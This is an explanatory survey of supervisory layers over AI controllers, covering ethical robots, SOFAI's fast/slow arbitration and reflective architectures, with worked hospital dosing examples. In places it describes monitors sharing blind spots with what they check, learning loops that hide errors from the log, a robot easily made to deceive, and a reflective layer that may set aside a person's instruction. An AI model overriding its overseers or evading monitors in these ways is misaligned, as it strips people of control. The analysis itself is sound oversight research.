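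The researchers could have added a tie-breaking rule, but they thought that ethicists should decide what the rule should be. In *Ethics for Autonomous Robots* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2015), a set of slides, they considered making the robot keep to its first choice and judged this "just as bad". That seems too harsh for these 33 runs, where committing to either stand-in would probably have prevented most of the 14 double failures. But a committed robot would do badly if the first person turned away from the hole unaided while the second kept walking. Choosing again each cycle also has a benefit, because the robot makes a new prediction from current positions, and errors shrink as it gets closer.

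### Four experiments with humanoid robots

Dieter Vanderelst and Winfield then built a version for small humanoid NAO robots. In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017), they call it the Ethical Layer and place it above a three-layer controller like those Gat described. In principle, the layer can check a goal such as delivering a package to room 221, a task such as opening the door, or a single arm movement. It translates goals and tasks into movements before simulating them.

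The test arena was 3 by 2.5 metres and had two small tables, A and B, one of which the researchers designated as dangerous. A red NAO robot stood in for the person, and a blue one had the Ethical Layer. About once a second, the layer inferred from the red robot's gaze which table it was heading for. It then simulated up to five destinations for the blue robot: the two tables and three points along the red robot's expected path. The simulation assumed that both robots walked in straight lines and stopped if they came within half a metre of each other.

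The layer turned each predicted final position into a safety value between 0 and 1:

safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

Here d is the distance in metres from the dangerous table. The value is about 0.08 at the table, 0.5 at 25 cm and 0.92 at 50 cm. If the person's value was 0.75 or lower, it became the score for the whole action. If it was higher, the score depended on the robot's own safety and on whether the action followed an order, with more weight given to the order. The layer imposed the best action only if it beat the next best by at least 0.2, a margin meant to prevent needless switching.

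Vanderelst and Winfield ran four experiments, each with five trials, to test whether the robot respected the order of Asimov's three laws: protect humans, then obey them, then protect itself.

| Experiment | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Self-preservation | The robot starts towards B, which is dangerous. The person stands still and gives no order. | The robot went to A instead. |
| 2. Obedience | As in experiment 1, but the person orders the robot to go to B. | The robot went to B despite the danger. |
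| 3. Human safety | The person walks towards A, which is dangerous. The robot starts towards B. | The robot stopped the person by crossing the path to A, then went to B. |
| 4. Safety before obedience | As in experiment 3, but the person has ordered the robot to go to B. | The robot stopped the person first, then obeyed the order. |

In experiment 3 the robot came closer to the dangerous table than the person did, so it accepted a risk that it had avoided in experiment 1. An earlier version of the paper, *An architecture for ethical robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016), includes a comparison for experiment 4 in which the researchers made A safe. The robot then ignored the walking person and went straight to B, so the danger at A had caused the delay in obeying.

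The same code produced all four results, which is good evidence that the layer can balance several priorities. However, the conditions were easy because the red robot walked at less than half the blue robot's speed, went straight to its target and always stopped when the blue robot blocked it.

The published formula also doesn't guarantee the right priorities. Suppose nobody has given an order, and one action would leave the person 35 cm from the danger. The person's safety value, and therefore the action's score, would be 0.73. Another action would keep the person safe but put the robot at the dangerous table, and it would score no more than 0.08. The layer would choose the first action, leaving the person at risk to protect the robot. This choice follows from the formula, although none of the four experiments produced it.

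Vanderelst and Winfield found another fault by experiment. In the 2016 version, they sent two stand-ins towards two dangerous tables at different speeds. They thought it reasonable for the robot to stop the one closer to danger and then try to reach the other, but it went to the slower one, which was further from danger. The layer had added the two safety values and picked the single action with the highest total, without accounting for a possible second rescue. They wrote that they had not foreseen this, and proposed formal verification, which means mathematically proving properties of the software, to find such faults in advance.

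### What simulation adds to rules

Winfield argued that the engine, unlike a rule base, needs no exhaustive list of hazards because it models them as they arise. In the hospital example, a program that simulated how quickly the woman's kidneys clear the drug could flag the 80 mg order even if no pharmacist had set a dose limit. It could do the same for an unusual combination of illnesses that no rule covered.

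The advantage has so far been more theoretical than measured. The e-puck's internal model was fixed in advance, and the group acknowledged that the robot could not respond to changes in its environment. In the NAO experiments, the researchers again specified where the danger was. Neither set of tests included a hazard that the designers had not specified, so neither measured how well simulation handles surprises. Winfield said in 2025 that there were still no ethical robots in real-world use.

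The engine replaces a list of situations with a prediction, but it still needs written rules. Somebody must decide that a collision scores 4 and that the person comes first. Changing those decisions can reverse the purpose of the design. In *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (2018), Winfield reported that it was "surprisingly easy" to make an ethical robot deceive or act aggressively. Some moral rules are also hard to express as scores for outcomes. A rule against lying, for example, may apply even when the lie would hurt nobody. Winfield asked the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper about the robot and quoted her reply in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015). She thought he could claim that it attends to one kind of moral consideration, but not that it can choose the right action all things considered.

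Predictions about people are probably the weakest part of the internal model. In most of these experiments, the model simulated a person as continuing at the same speed in the same direction. This worked well when one robot with an engine moved through a corridor among five without one. The robot travelled slightly farther, but the chance of another robot coming within its safety radius fell to zero. When two robots with engines approached each other, they passed without trouble in four of five runs. In the fifth, each predicted that the other would go straight on, so both turned into the same space and had to shuffle around each other.

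Winfield also described a richer model in which the robot calls out "danger!" to the person. If the person answers "ok, understood", the robot reclassifies them from irresponsible to responsible and doesn't intervene. This respects the wishes of someone who knows about the hole, but it makes their safety depend on one spoken reply, which a distracted person might give without looking.

A more accurate model usually takes longer to run. Winfield's 2014 chapter cites a complex humanoid, ECCE-Robot, whose simulation ran at about a quarter of real-time speed on a workstation. At that speed, simulating 10 seconds of a single action would take about 40 seconds, too long to keep the person from falling into the hole. Winfield suggested starting the engine only when something nearby begins to move, slowing the robot down to gain time, and using a more detailed simulation where the hazard seems greater.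 Each measure requires a quick judgement about danger before the simulation has finished.

When the engine makes a mistake, an engineer can look for it in the recorded positions, predictions and scores. The robot couldn't explain its choices to a bystander, because Vanderelst and Winfield did not build the 2016 design's explanation module for the experiments. With that module, the robot might tell a person that it had blocked room 221 because the room was dangerous.

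### When the simulator is itself a network

The 2016 paper distinguishes two ways of predicting an action's outcome. A simulator calculates the outcome from a model of the world. An associative predictor maps the action directly to a stored or learned outcome, and it can be anything from a lookup table to a neural network. Vanderelst and Winfield cited an earlier robot whose network predicted how its sensor readings would change after each action. They expected association to need less computing, and simulation to cope better with situations new to the robot.

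A learned world model is a network trained on recordings to predict the next state of a scene from the current state and an action. A supervisor can simulate several seconds of movement by feeding each prediction back into the network, without hand-written physics. Such a network could replace the simulator in the consequence engine without changing the rest of the loop.

A network trained on recordings can learn patterns that nobody knows how to write down, such as how a crowd parts or how a child reacts to an approaching robot. But engineers can't read its assumptions and work out when they will fail, as they can with a written assumption such as "people walk in straight lines". The network may fail in exactly the rare cases the supervisor is meant to catch. If few of the recordings show anyone falling into a hole, it may predict that the person walks straight across. If the controller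 learned from the same recordings, the two may share a blind spot, a kind of error that neither detects.

Errors also build up. If a network predicts each half-second step correctly 99 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get all 20 steps of a 10-second sequence right only about 82 percent of the time. The search for the best action makes matters worse. If the network wrongly predicts that one dangerous action out of 30 is harmless, that action may receive the best score, so the engine will tend to select it. Written simulators have this weakness too, but engineers can examine their equations to find which actions wrongly appear safe.

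People can keep some control over a learned simulator if it predicts things they can observe. If the network outputs positions, a written rule can still score them, and the supervisor can compare them with everyone's actual positions half a second later. If the errors exceed a limit, the supervisor can stop the robot and call a person, without anyone needing to understand the network. This comparison tests predictions only for actions the robot carries out. If the network wrongly predicts that turning right would hurt someone, the robot doesn't turn right, so the supervisor doesn't discover the mistake. The check would be much harder if the network output only a danger score, because the supervisor would have no predicted positions to compare with the real ones.

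## How does a supervisor choose between a learned solver and a reasoning solver?

Researchers at IBM and several universities designed SOFAI (Slow and Fast AI), in which a supervisor oversees two solvers for the same task. The fast solver answers from experience, and the slow one reasons its way to an answer. The supervisor decides, case by case, whether the fast answer is good enough. The design borrows from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who divided human thought into a quick, intuitive System 1 and an effortful System 2.

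*Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of this choice. The fast solver is typically a trained model and therefore a black box. The slow solver is typically a knowledge-based program, such as a planner that searches through sequences of actions. The fast solver always runs first. A metacognitive module above both solvers then judges its answer and decides whether to call the slow solver, which never starts otherwise.

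The module keeps a "model of self" that records past decisions, which solver made each one, and how well each turned out. This makes the module a reflective supervisor, although it needs no information about how either solver works internally.

### The arbitration rule

The group's main test used an agent that crosses a grid one cell at a time, looking for a goal whose position it doesn't know. The agent can enter forbidden cells and make forbidden moves, but it loses 50 points for each constraint it breaks. It also loses 4 points for each move and gains 10 for reaching the goal. The total is the agent's reward, which is nearly always negative.

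Before each move, the fast solver proposes an action a and reports its confidence c. The designers set the risk aversion r between 0 and 1, with higher values for situations in which mistakes matter more. The module then works through these steps:

1. It computes its trust in the fast solver as min(c, v), where v is the share of that solver's past moves that broke no constraint. If this trust is above r and the reward so far is not clearly worse than usual for the current cell, the fast move stands.
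2. Otherwise, it estimates the cost of the slow solver as that solver's expected running time divided by the time remaining. If the cost is above 1, there isn't enough time, and the fast move stands.
3. With a small probability, ε(1 − r), it picks one of the two solvers by a coin toss, so that it keeps gathering experience with both.
4. In all other cases, it calls the slow solver only if this inequality holds:

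expected reward(slow) − expected reward(fast) ≥ cost − ρ

The expected rewards come from past results, and a higher r gives broken constraints more weight in them. The number ρ summarises what the module has learned by replaying old decisions.

Suppose the fast solver is 90 percent confident but has broken constraints in 30 percent of its past moves. Its trust score is 0.7. With r at 0.8, the module considers the slow solver, which would need 200 of the remaining 1,000 milliseconds, or 0.2 of the time left. If the expected gain, scaled to be comparable with that fraction, is 0.15 and ρ is 0, the module keeps the fast solver's move. If ρ is 0.1, the threshold drops to 0.1 and the module calls the slow solver.

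The published listing contains two apparent sign errors. The first is in the check that compares the reward so far with 0.95 times the average, a factor the paper describes as a small tolerance. If the average is −100, the threshold is −95, so a path at −96 would fail the check even though it is better than average. The second is in the formula for ρ, which gives a negative value when the slow solver did better, although the text says the value should be positive. The reported results match the text, so the program that produced them is probably correct. Readers can find such errors, like the missing branch in Arkin's first listing, because the whole rule is only about fifteen lines long.

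### Replaying past decisions

Between tasks, the module does two further jobs, which *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence* (Fabiano, Ganapini and colleagues, 2025) describes for the grid. The first is learning. Whenever the agent reaches the goal, the module records the agent's move from every cell on the path, the solver that chose it, the penalty that followed and where the agent ended up. The fast solver picks its moves from this record, so it can reuse good moves that the slow solver worked out earlier.

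The module's second job is reflection. After every 25 trajectories, or complete paths, it takes the most recent 20 percent of its stored paths. It keeps each path up to the first move by the fast solver and recomputes the rest with the slow solver alone. If the recomputed paths score higher, ρ rises and the module calls the slow solver more readily.

When the module accepts a fast move, it gets no evidence of what the slow solver would have done. Reflection estimates this with a replay. But the comparison uses the slow solver as the standard, so an error that both solvers make leaves ρ unchanged.

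### The grid experiment

Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues generated 10 random grids, each with 18 forbidden cells and four forbidden moves, and ran 500 trajectories on each. One move in ten took the agent somewhere other than intended. The fast solver chose the move with the best recorded reward, except that in some versions it moved at random a set share of the time. These are the results with 25 percent random moves:

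| Solver | Average reward (standard deviation) | Average length | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast alone | −452.64 (652.03) | 12.15 | 1.32 ms |
| Slow alone | −208.07 (436.69) | 11.47 | 235.84 ms |
| SOFAI | −121.50 (191.13) | 9.44 | 69.55 ms |

SOFAI earned more than either solver alone and took less than a third of the slow solver's time. A likely reason it earned more is that the slow solver never learns from the trials, while the fast one builds up a record of what happened on that particular grid, including the results of the slow solver's moves.

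The slow solver also does not rely on reasoning alone. It follows a psychological model of choice in which attention switches between two aims, respecting the constraints and arriving quickly, until one move has enough support. The scores for each move come from earlier reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) on the same grid. A person can follow the procedure, but how well it works depends on these learned scores.

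The strongest result for supervision came from the worst fast solver, which moved entirely at random. That solver averaged −3,244.77 alone, but SOFAI averaged −213.22 with it, almost as good as the slow solver. The module detected from the fast solver's results that it was useless, as Minsky's B-brain was meant to do with an A-brain it didn't understand. This was possible because every broken constraint immediately produced a penalty, which is rarely true outside a simulation.

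Better fast solvers gradually took over. One that never moved at random made most of the moves after about 150 trajectories. The group compares this to a person learning to drive. For auditors, it also means that the black box's share of decisions grows after the first tests.

Raising risk aversion from 0 to 1 reduced the average number of violated constraints per trajectory from 1.75 to 0.94 and raised the slow solver's share of moves from 22 to 34 percent. The standard deviations, 3.25 and 2.17, were larger than the averages, so most trajectories probably broke few or no constraints while some broke many. The count of 0.94 at the most cautious setting may be too low. With 0.94 violations and 9.44 moves, the penalties should add up to a reward of about −75, but the reported reward was −121.50. Perhaps a move that breaks two constraints is counted as one violation.

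The reward at risk aversion 1 is the same as SOFAI's in the table above. At risk aversion 0, SOFAI averaged −201.44, barely better than the slow solver alone, so its lead in quality seems to depend heavily on the risk aversion setting.

The paper's appendix weakens the claim further. In another set of runs, with four forbidden moves and the same 25 percent randomness, the slow solver alone had an average reward of −157.71, while SOFAI with reflection averaged −195.66. With three forbidden moves, the averages were −40.26 and −94.00. SOFAI was still faster, taking about 34 milliseconds against 101 in the first comparison. The appendix doesn't give the risk aversion for these runs, which might explain part of the difference in rewards. The evidence that SOFAI saves time is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it makes better decisions than its slow solver.

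### Planning with a validator

The grid module had to estimate how good a move would be. In planning, the solver produces a complete sequence of actions, so a program can simulate the plan and count the goals it achieves.

*Fast and Slow Planning* (Fabiano, Horesh and colleagues, 2023) describes such a version. One of its fast solvers retrieves the stored plan whose problem is most similar. Another, Plansformer, is a language model trained on planning problems. After the system has solved 20 problems of a given type, the module multiplies the fast solver's confidence by its average past success and compares the product with a threshold of 0.6. A solver with 90 percent confidence and 70 percent past success scores 0.63, so the module is ready to use its plan. If past success falls to 60 percent, the score is 0.54, and the module further evaluates the plan's quality and the resources the slow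 planner would need. In both cases, the validator must approve the plan before it is used.

The group gave the system 700 problems in which a mechanical arm rearranges blocks, with a limit of 60 seconds each. The best version solved 671, while the slow planner, Fast Downward, solved 586 by itself. On 240 harder problems about what several agents know, with a limit of 90 seconds, the best version solved 222 and the slow planner solved 149.

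Those totals overstate SOFAI's performance, because a problem counted as solved if the plan achieved at least half of the goals. On the harder problems, a version that retrieved a stored plan at random solved 181 by this measure, 32 more than the slow planner. Much of the gain may therefore have come from accepting partial plans rather than from choosing well between solvers. A partial plan can be useful when the alternative is nothing, but half of a plan to evacuate a building might be worse than none. Designers can require full correctness by changing only the threshold for counting a problem as solved.

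The 2025 article by Fabiano and colleagues reports fully correct plans for six types of problem, with 100 problems of each type:

| Planner | Correct plans | Shortest possible plans | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plansformer alone | 70.83% | 68.00% | 2.21 s |
| Fast Downward alone | 76.17% | 76.17% | 17.07 s |
| SOFAI with Fast Downward | 84.33% | 81.00% | 8.72 s |
| LPG alone | 100% | 45.50% | 0.66 s |
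| SOFAI with LPG | 100% | 76.17% | 2.44 s |

With Fast Downward as the slow solver and Plansformer as the fast one, SOFAI produced more correct plans than either solver alone. It took about half as long as Fast Downward, but about four times as long as Plansformer. LPG, another symbolic planner, solved every problem alone in about a quarter of the time SOFAI took with LPG as its slow solver. LPG was also faster than Plansformer, and the benefit of combining them was shorter plans. Whether the combination is worthwhile therefore depends on which slow solver is available.

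### A second try for a language model

In the designs so far, the module could only accept the fast answer or replace it. *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models* (Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) lets the module also return the answer for revision. In this version, SOFAI-LM, the fast solver is an ordinary language model and the slow solver is a reasoning model, meaning a language model trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers. The module checks the first answer and, if it finds a problem, describes it to the fast solver and requests another answer. If the answers stop improving or the fast solver reaches a maximum number of tries, the module calls the reasoning model.

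One task was to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. The module scores each colouring by the fraction of connections whose ends have different colours, and accepts only a score of 1. In one example with ten points and four colours, the model gave the connected points h, i and j the same colour. The module listed the three conflicts and added a solved example with just those points, and the model's next colouring was correct. In another run, the second attempt fixed those conflicts but created a new one elsewhere, so the module switched to the reasoning model.

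SOFAI-LM solved 42 percent of the solvable 25-point networks, while the reasoning model alone solved 2 percent. On programs with deliberately inserted bugs, SOFAI-LM repaired 70 percent of those in Python and 73 percent of those in C++, compared with 37 and 40 percent for the reasoning model. The module sent each repair to an online service that ran hidden tests and returned the share passed, along with a failed case.

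The comparison was uneven, because the ordinary model had up to 15 attempts with feedback from a perfect checker, while the reasoning model had no such feedback. The results are good evidence that outside correction helps a language model, but weaker evidence that the ordinary model had become the better reasoner. All the models were small, with about 8 billion parameters, so the gap may differ in size for much larger ones.

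The fast model did better with a detailed list of its errors than with the same content compressed into one line. When the module called the reasoning model, showing it the failed attempts improved its program repairs but made its colourings worse. Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that a program with one bug needs only a local fix, whereas a bad colouring may have to be redone completely.

The module works without information about the language model's internals, but somebody has to write a correctness check for each kind of task. This is easy for a colouring, even one that is hard to find, but harder for a program, which may pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody thought to test. The hospital's dosing program would need a function that returns 1 for a correct dose, and such a function would leave little need for the network.

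### When nobody can write the check

*SmarAI* (Agbaria and Dubinsky, 2025) describes a system for interpreting pictures, a task with no such function. The system, SmartAI, pairs ChatGPT 4o with Scone, a knowledge base that stores concepts and the relations between them. An orchestrator is supposed to judge whether ChatGPT's description is complete and, if it isn't, query Scone and merge the answers.

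Agbaria and Dubinsky tested the combination of ChatGPT and Scone on one picture, a road curving through a forest with a warning sign at the edge. ChatGPT 4o detected the sign but didn't identify it, and a more advanced model, o1, suggested a narrow or humpback bridge. Scone correctly identified a slight curve to the right. However, people did the orchestrator's job. They read ChatGPT's description, noticed what was missing and wrote the question for Scone. The demonstration supports combining the two technologies, but it doesn't automate the supervisor's job. Agbaria and Dubinsky plan to train an AI model to do it, so a black box would make the choice. *Think²* (2026) goes further by having the same base language model choose between quick and careful treatment and then write the answer.

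Without a check, a module has to rely mainly on the fast solver's confidence and past record. Bailo (2026), in *System Switch*, measured how far confidence can be trusted, using small decision models that play the shooting game Doom. A rule-based program supplied the correct answers. Five of the models were about equally accurate, choosing the right command in 54 to 60 percent of 600 test questions. But the probability that a model had reported more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one ranged from 0.60 to 0.89, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

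This score largely determined whether handing decisions over was useful. Bailo passed the 30 percent of decisions with the lowest confidence to a reasoning model and compared the result with passing on the same number at random. The advantage over random selection tended to be larger for models with higher scores. A designer who picks the most accurate fast solver may therefore get one whose low confidence carries little information.

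Even the best score was partly misleading, because that model's confidence was high in fights, where it was nearly always right, and low in decisions about when to leave, where it was always wrong. Within a single kind of situation, its confidence hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Its score also fell from 0.89 to 0.72 when Bailo shuffled the order of the options.

No version finished the level in live play, with or without the reasoning model. The description of the game didn't show whether a closed door was locked, so the reasoning model, once told that some doors need keys, treated ordinary doors as locked. More careful reasoning could not make up for the missing information, just as Arkin's rules could not make up for a wrong label.

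SOFAI's rule partly protects against an overconfident solver by capping trust at v, the share of past moves without a violation. But v is an average over all situations. If the hospital's network had a clean record for 97 percent of patients and failed mainly on those with weak kidneys, its trust score for the 74-year-old woman could still be as high as 0.97. A separate record for each kind of patient would help if someone had thought to track weak kidneys as a category and the hospital had seen enough such patients.

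### What the module is tuned for

Francesca Rossi, who helped design SOFAI, presents it as a means of oversight as well as a way to save computing time. Brodsky's *Can AI learn to second-guess itself?*, published on IBM's own site, quotes her as saying that people can audit its decisions, trace which solver the module used and adjust the module's settings. An organisation could also write separate evaluators for different countries and update them without retraining the language model.

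The published rule supports the first part of that claim. Anyone can read it, and with a log of trust scores, costs and expected rewards they could see why the module kept a fast move, though not why the fast solver proposed it. Risk aversion is also a useful control because it is a single number with a measured effect on violations. None of the experiments tested whether people who used these controls understood the system better or corrected it sooner.

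The rule selects for high reward within a reasonable time, so it favours obeying a constraint only when the penalty makes that worthwhile. Suppose the agent can avoid a forbidden cell by making three extra moves. The detour loses 12 points and the violation loses 50, so a solver that maximises reward goes around. If the designers had set the penalty at 5, the same solver would go straight through, and the module would record a good decision. A harm without any penalty would not affect the module's choice. In Arkin's governor, by contrast, a single prohibition that applies stops the attack, whatever the gain. A designer who needs a limit that always holds would have to add a separate supervisor to enforce it, such as a shield, which permits only actions from which safety can still be maintained.

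The module's behaviour under time pressure matters even more for safety. If the slow solver would take too long, the grid module returns the fast move, however low the confidence in it. *Dual Process Motion Planning* (Yan, Fabiano and Abate, 2026) describes a system related to SOFAI that has the same default. A neural network proposes a robot's path, and the system accepts it only if a check confirms that it reaches the goal without a collision. Otherwise, a slower solver based on explicit equations takes over. If that solver finds no satisfactory path in time, the system falls back on the network's best proposal, which has already failed the check.

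That default makes sense in a benchmark, where giving no answer scores the same as giving a wrong one. In the hospital, it would send the 80 mg order to the pharmacy because the careful calculation was taking too long. The 2023 planner has a better option: it can return no plan when the slow solver runs out of time and the fast plan is unacceptable. A dosing system could page the doctor in that case.

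## What do the designs for a fully reflective top layer specify?

SOFAI's module evaluates its solvers by their past results, but it does not revise the task, the penalties or most of its own arbitration rule. Some designers want a top layer that can also revise the system's goals, learn from its interventions, and detect when the whole approach to a task no longer fits the facts. Three designs from 2023 to 2026 describe such a layer. None of their designers reports a complete working version, so the designs' value depends largely on how precisely they specify what to build.

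### A learning agent with a reflective layer

*Reflective Artificial Intelligence* (Lewis and Sarkadi, 2023) argues that when people solve a problem, they also consider what the activity is for and how their actions affect others. For example, a good chess player could beat a child almost every time, but may choose a different move to show the child more of the game. Mainstream AI systems have no such step. Amazon's recruiting tool, for instance, learned from past hiring decisions and discriminated by gender. It could not compare its choices with any social norm, so it could not stop or correct itself.

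The design combines two existing ones. The first is a learning agent from Russell and Norvig's widely used AI textbook, which has four parts. A performance element chooses actions, a critic scores the results against a fixed standard, a learning element uses the scores to improve the performance element, and a problem generator suggests unfamiliar actions to try. The second is a loop from research on self-adaptive software, in which a system learns models of itself and its surroundings, reasons with them, and can act on the conclusions.

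Lewis and Sarkadi place this loop above the learning agent as a reflective layer. The layer reads sensor data and intended actions. It can block an action or change the goals that the critic uses to score the agent. Changing the goals goes well beyond SOFAI's powers, because it changes what the agent learns to do. Lewis and Sarkadi keep the layer separate because earlier work on self-monitoring software found that separation makes such systems easier to understand and analyse.

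The designs divide reflective agents into four tiers, each adding an ability. The right-hand column applies each tier to the invented dosing case, in which a network proposed 80 mg for a woman with weak kidneys.

| Tier | What it adds | What it might do in the dosing case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models of the system and of others, with "what if" reasoning about proposed actions | Predict that 80 mg would build up in the patient's blood, and block the order |
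| 2 | Learning those models from experience | Detect that doctors keep lowering the network's doses for patients with weak kidneys |
| 3 | Proposing several different courses of action | Offer 40 mg, a drug that leaves the body by another route, or a handover to the doctor |
| 4 | Expressing the learned models in new forms | Turn hundreds of separate corrections into one formula that links dose to kidney function |

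Tier 1 closely resembles working systems, since Lewis and Sarkadi base it on the consequence engine that Winfield's group built for robots. The higher tiers depend much more on unfinished research.

### Three loops through the dosing system

The paper describes eight reflective loops, which are routes by which information can travel between the layers. Loop 1 governs behaviour and runs from the actuators to reflective reasoning and back. In the hospital, the network sends the 80 mg order towards the pharmacy and the reflective layer intercepts it. The layer's model of the patient predicts that the drug would build up. Its model of the system includes the network's poor record with patients who have weak kidneys, and its model of the staff might include the night pharmacist's habit of rarely questioning an order. The layer blocks the order and requests a different dose. It can do this without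 the written ceiling that the simple supervisor needed, provided its models are accurate.

Loop 2 learns from experience. It runs from the sensors through reflective learning, the reflective models and reflective reasoning to the critic. Suppose the doctor orders 40 mg, and a blood test the next day shows more of the drug than the layer predicted. Reflective learning then corrects the model of how quickly weak kidneys clear the drug. If the same error has appeared in other patients, reflective reasoning gives the critic a stricter standard for scoring their doses.

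In loop 5, the network learns from blocked actions. When the reflective layer blocks a dose of 80 mg, it reports the block to the critic, the critic gives that dose a bad score, and the learning element adjusts the network. For the next such patient, the network might propose 45 mg, so the layer would have less to block.

This saves the doctor's time, but it also makes the two layers less independent. Suppose the reflective model wrongly predicts that patients on a certain antibiotic clear the drug slowly. The reflective layer blocks correct doses for them, the network learns to propose doses that are too low, and the layer stops blocking its orders. The log would then show fewer blocked orders, just as it would if the doses had improved.

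Other loops bring in goals from outside. Under loop 4, an operator writes a new goal or standard directly into the reflective models. If the hospital lowered its ceiling from 50 to 40 mg, the layer could enforce the new limit at once without retraining the network, which is one of the design's clearest benefits for control. Under loop 3, the agent learns new norms from what it observes, such as signs or spoken instructions. This helps in places its designers never visited, but it also lets anyone who can put up a sign try to change the agent's behaviour.

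The design also allows the reflective layer to weigh its goals against one another and to dismiss one "when necessary". The layer may decide that a person's instruction conflicts with its existing goals. The architecture doesn't specify which goals the layer must always keep. Someone would have to add a list of them, and a hospital would want it to include the dose ceiling and the doctor's right to stop an order.

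### What Lewis and Sarkadi leave open

The paper specifies which parts exchange information and why, but leaves the contents of the parts to whoever builds them. Any learning method will do if it produces a model and keeps updating it while the system runs. Lewis and Sarkadi recommend models that people can interpret, partly because the layer's own reasoning programs could then use them too.

The designs are presented as incomplete, and their abstract says only that they "sketch an architecture". Nobody has yet defined exactly what each loop computes or how the parts should connect. There is also no general method for translating between a network's numbers and the symbols that a reasoning program uses. This gap is serious because the top layer would reason in symbols about the network's output. The robots in Winfield's experiments avoided the problem because a tracking system supplied positions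 in a form the simulator could use.

Lewis and Sarkadi list further research challenges. An agent would have to learn readable models while operating in a complex environment, and build new simulations when it needs them. It would have to simulate how other agents and organisations think and behave under different norms. Designers would need ways to involve the people affected and turn their values into formal models, without assuming that everyone interprets those values alike. They would also need shared tools and measures for comparing reflective agents.

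Lewis and Sarkadi cite a 2023 experiment as an existing, though "very simplistic", example of a reflective layer. In it, Aishwaryaprajna and Lewis added a simple governor to agents controlled by evolved neural networks. The agents gathered food in a simulation where taking too much could exhaust the supply, and the governor moderated them enough to keep the foraging sustainable. The experiment supports the claim that a reflective layer can restrain a neural controller, but it doesn't test the learning, the alternatives or the rewriting of models that distinguish the higher tiers.

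Those higher tiers also make the layer harder to audit. An engineer who approves a tier 1 layer knows which models it will use next month, but a tier 4 layer may have replaced its models by then. A new model may be easier to read if the layer has condensed many corrections into one short formula, but someone still has to review it because the original approval doesn't cover it.

### A transparent core under a metacognitive umbrella

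The Comprehensible Configurable Adaptive Cognitive Structure, or CCACS, comes from Ihor Ivliev, a business data analyst who says he is "definitely not an expert or researcher". He proposed it in a series of forum posts. Ivliev (2025), in *The CCACS Concept*, describes four layers:

1. The transparent core holds "thinking tools", which are formal versions of methods such as deduction, causal analysis and comparing options.
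2. The mediating layer controls what passes between the core and the opaque AI. It adapts to the importance of the task, the AI's confidence and the available resources.
3. The opaque layer contains statistical models, generative AI and other black-box components.
4. The metacognitive umbrella supervises the whole process and makes the system question its own work.

Ivliev gives the core priority and would add opaque components only where they are needed. In the hospital, that would mean starting with written pharmacology and using the network for what the pharmacology doesn't cover.

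The umbrella intervenes at three points. Before processing, it looks for ambiguities and omissions in the task. During processing, it checks that the reasoning is consistent. Before the answer goes out, it compares the answer with the original aim and looks for ways someone might misread it. For the 74-year-old woman, the first check could detect that the record has no kidney test, a gap that would have let the 80 mg order past the simple supervisor. The last check could catch an order for "40 mg" that doesn't say whether the nurse should give it once or every day.

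To ask about a missing kidney test, the top layer needs either a list of what the record should contain or a model that can predict its contents. A list makes the top layer a readable rule base, with the usual gaps. A language model might catch omissions that nobody listed, but it would make the top layer a black box. Ivliev proposes triggering some questions automatically and leaving others to the AI component's discretion, but doesn't say which.

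### Scores, thresholds and the circuit breaker

Another of Ivliev's posts, *How to build AI you can actually Trust*, illustrates the layers with a patient who may be having a stroke. The opaque layer detects a stroke pattern. The mediating layer gives this finding a trust score of 72 percent, based on earlier scans and vital signs, and the core matches it to a written protocol. The umbrella then finds a do-not-resuscitate order and refers the case to a person. This referral is sensible because a correct diagnosis doesn't settle how much treatment the patient should get.

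The post calls the trust score a Causal Fidelity Score and gives a formula:

score = (causal coherence × evidence weight) / (opacity penalty + 1)

Causal coherence measures how well a finding agrees with formal reasoning. Evidence weight measures how stable the supporting signals are, for example with SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to a model's output. The opacity penalty is higher for black-box models. The mediating layer blocks any finding that scores below 0.7.

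If coherence and evidence can't exceed 1, a model with a penalty above about 0.43 can never reach 0.7, however good its findings are. Whoever sets the penalty therefore decides whether a network may contribute at all, and the post doesn't explain how to set it. The dosing network could also receive a high evidence weight for a consistent mistake, because its SHAP values would be very stable if it always relied on body weight and ignored the kidneys.

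The rules for handing over to a person are also less clear than the stroke example suggests. Later in the same thread, Ivliev describes an "ethical circuit breaker" with four conditions: the patient is over 75, has several serious illnesses, the confidence is below 0.88, and the system is running above 85 percent of its capacity. The accompanying text links low confidence and high load with "and". If all four conditions must hold, the breaker could never trigger for a 74-year-old, or for an older patient who arrives on a quiet night, when a doctor is most likely to have time. Other rules in the post might still stop such a case, but the post doesn't say which rule takes precedence.

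Some of the numbers can't be right. One measure divides the number of unvalidated findings by the number of fully validated rules, and the example divides 12 by 0.7, though a count of rules must be a whole number. According to the post, validation trials produced the 0.88 threshold, but nobody has built the system. Figures like these illustrate what a specification might contain, and a builder would have to replace them.

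### The later version and its norm module

*Architecting Trust* presents a generalised version, G-CCACS. It adds a module, the NormKernel, which interprets formal ethical rules and rankings of values that the affected groups have helped to write. When the module detects a conflict, or a safety metric crosses its limit, the Ethical Escalation Protocol takes over. Its stages range from closer monitoring to a complete halt, and some require a person's judgement. For example, if a system that assesses claims for social benefits produced a possibly biased decision, the protocol could stop the case and send it to a caseworker with the full context.

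G-CCACS also grades its knowledge from G4, an unconfirmed pattern, to G1, a rule that has passed the strictest validation. The core runs only G1 rules. In a hypothetical case from the thread under *How to build AI you can actually Trust*, the opaque layer outputs a pattern suggesting that steroids are disturbing a patient's heart rhythm by lowering potassium. Researchers check the pattern against 12,000 past cases and then in three hospitals over six months, and it becomes a written rule about when to monitor potassium and withhold certain drugs.

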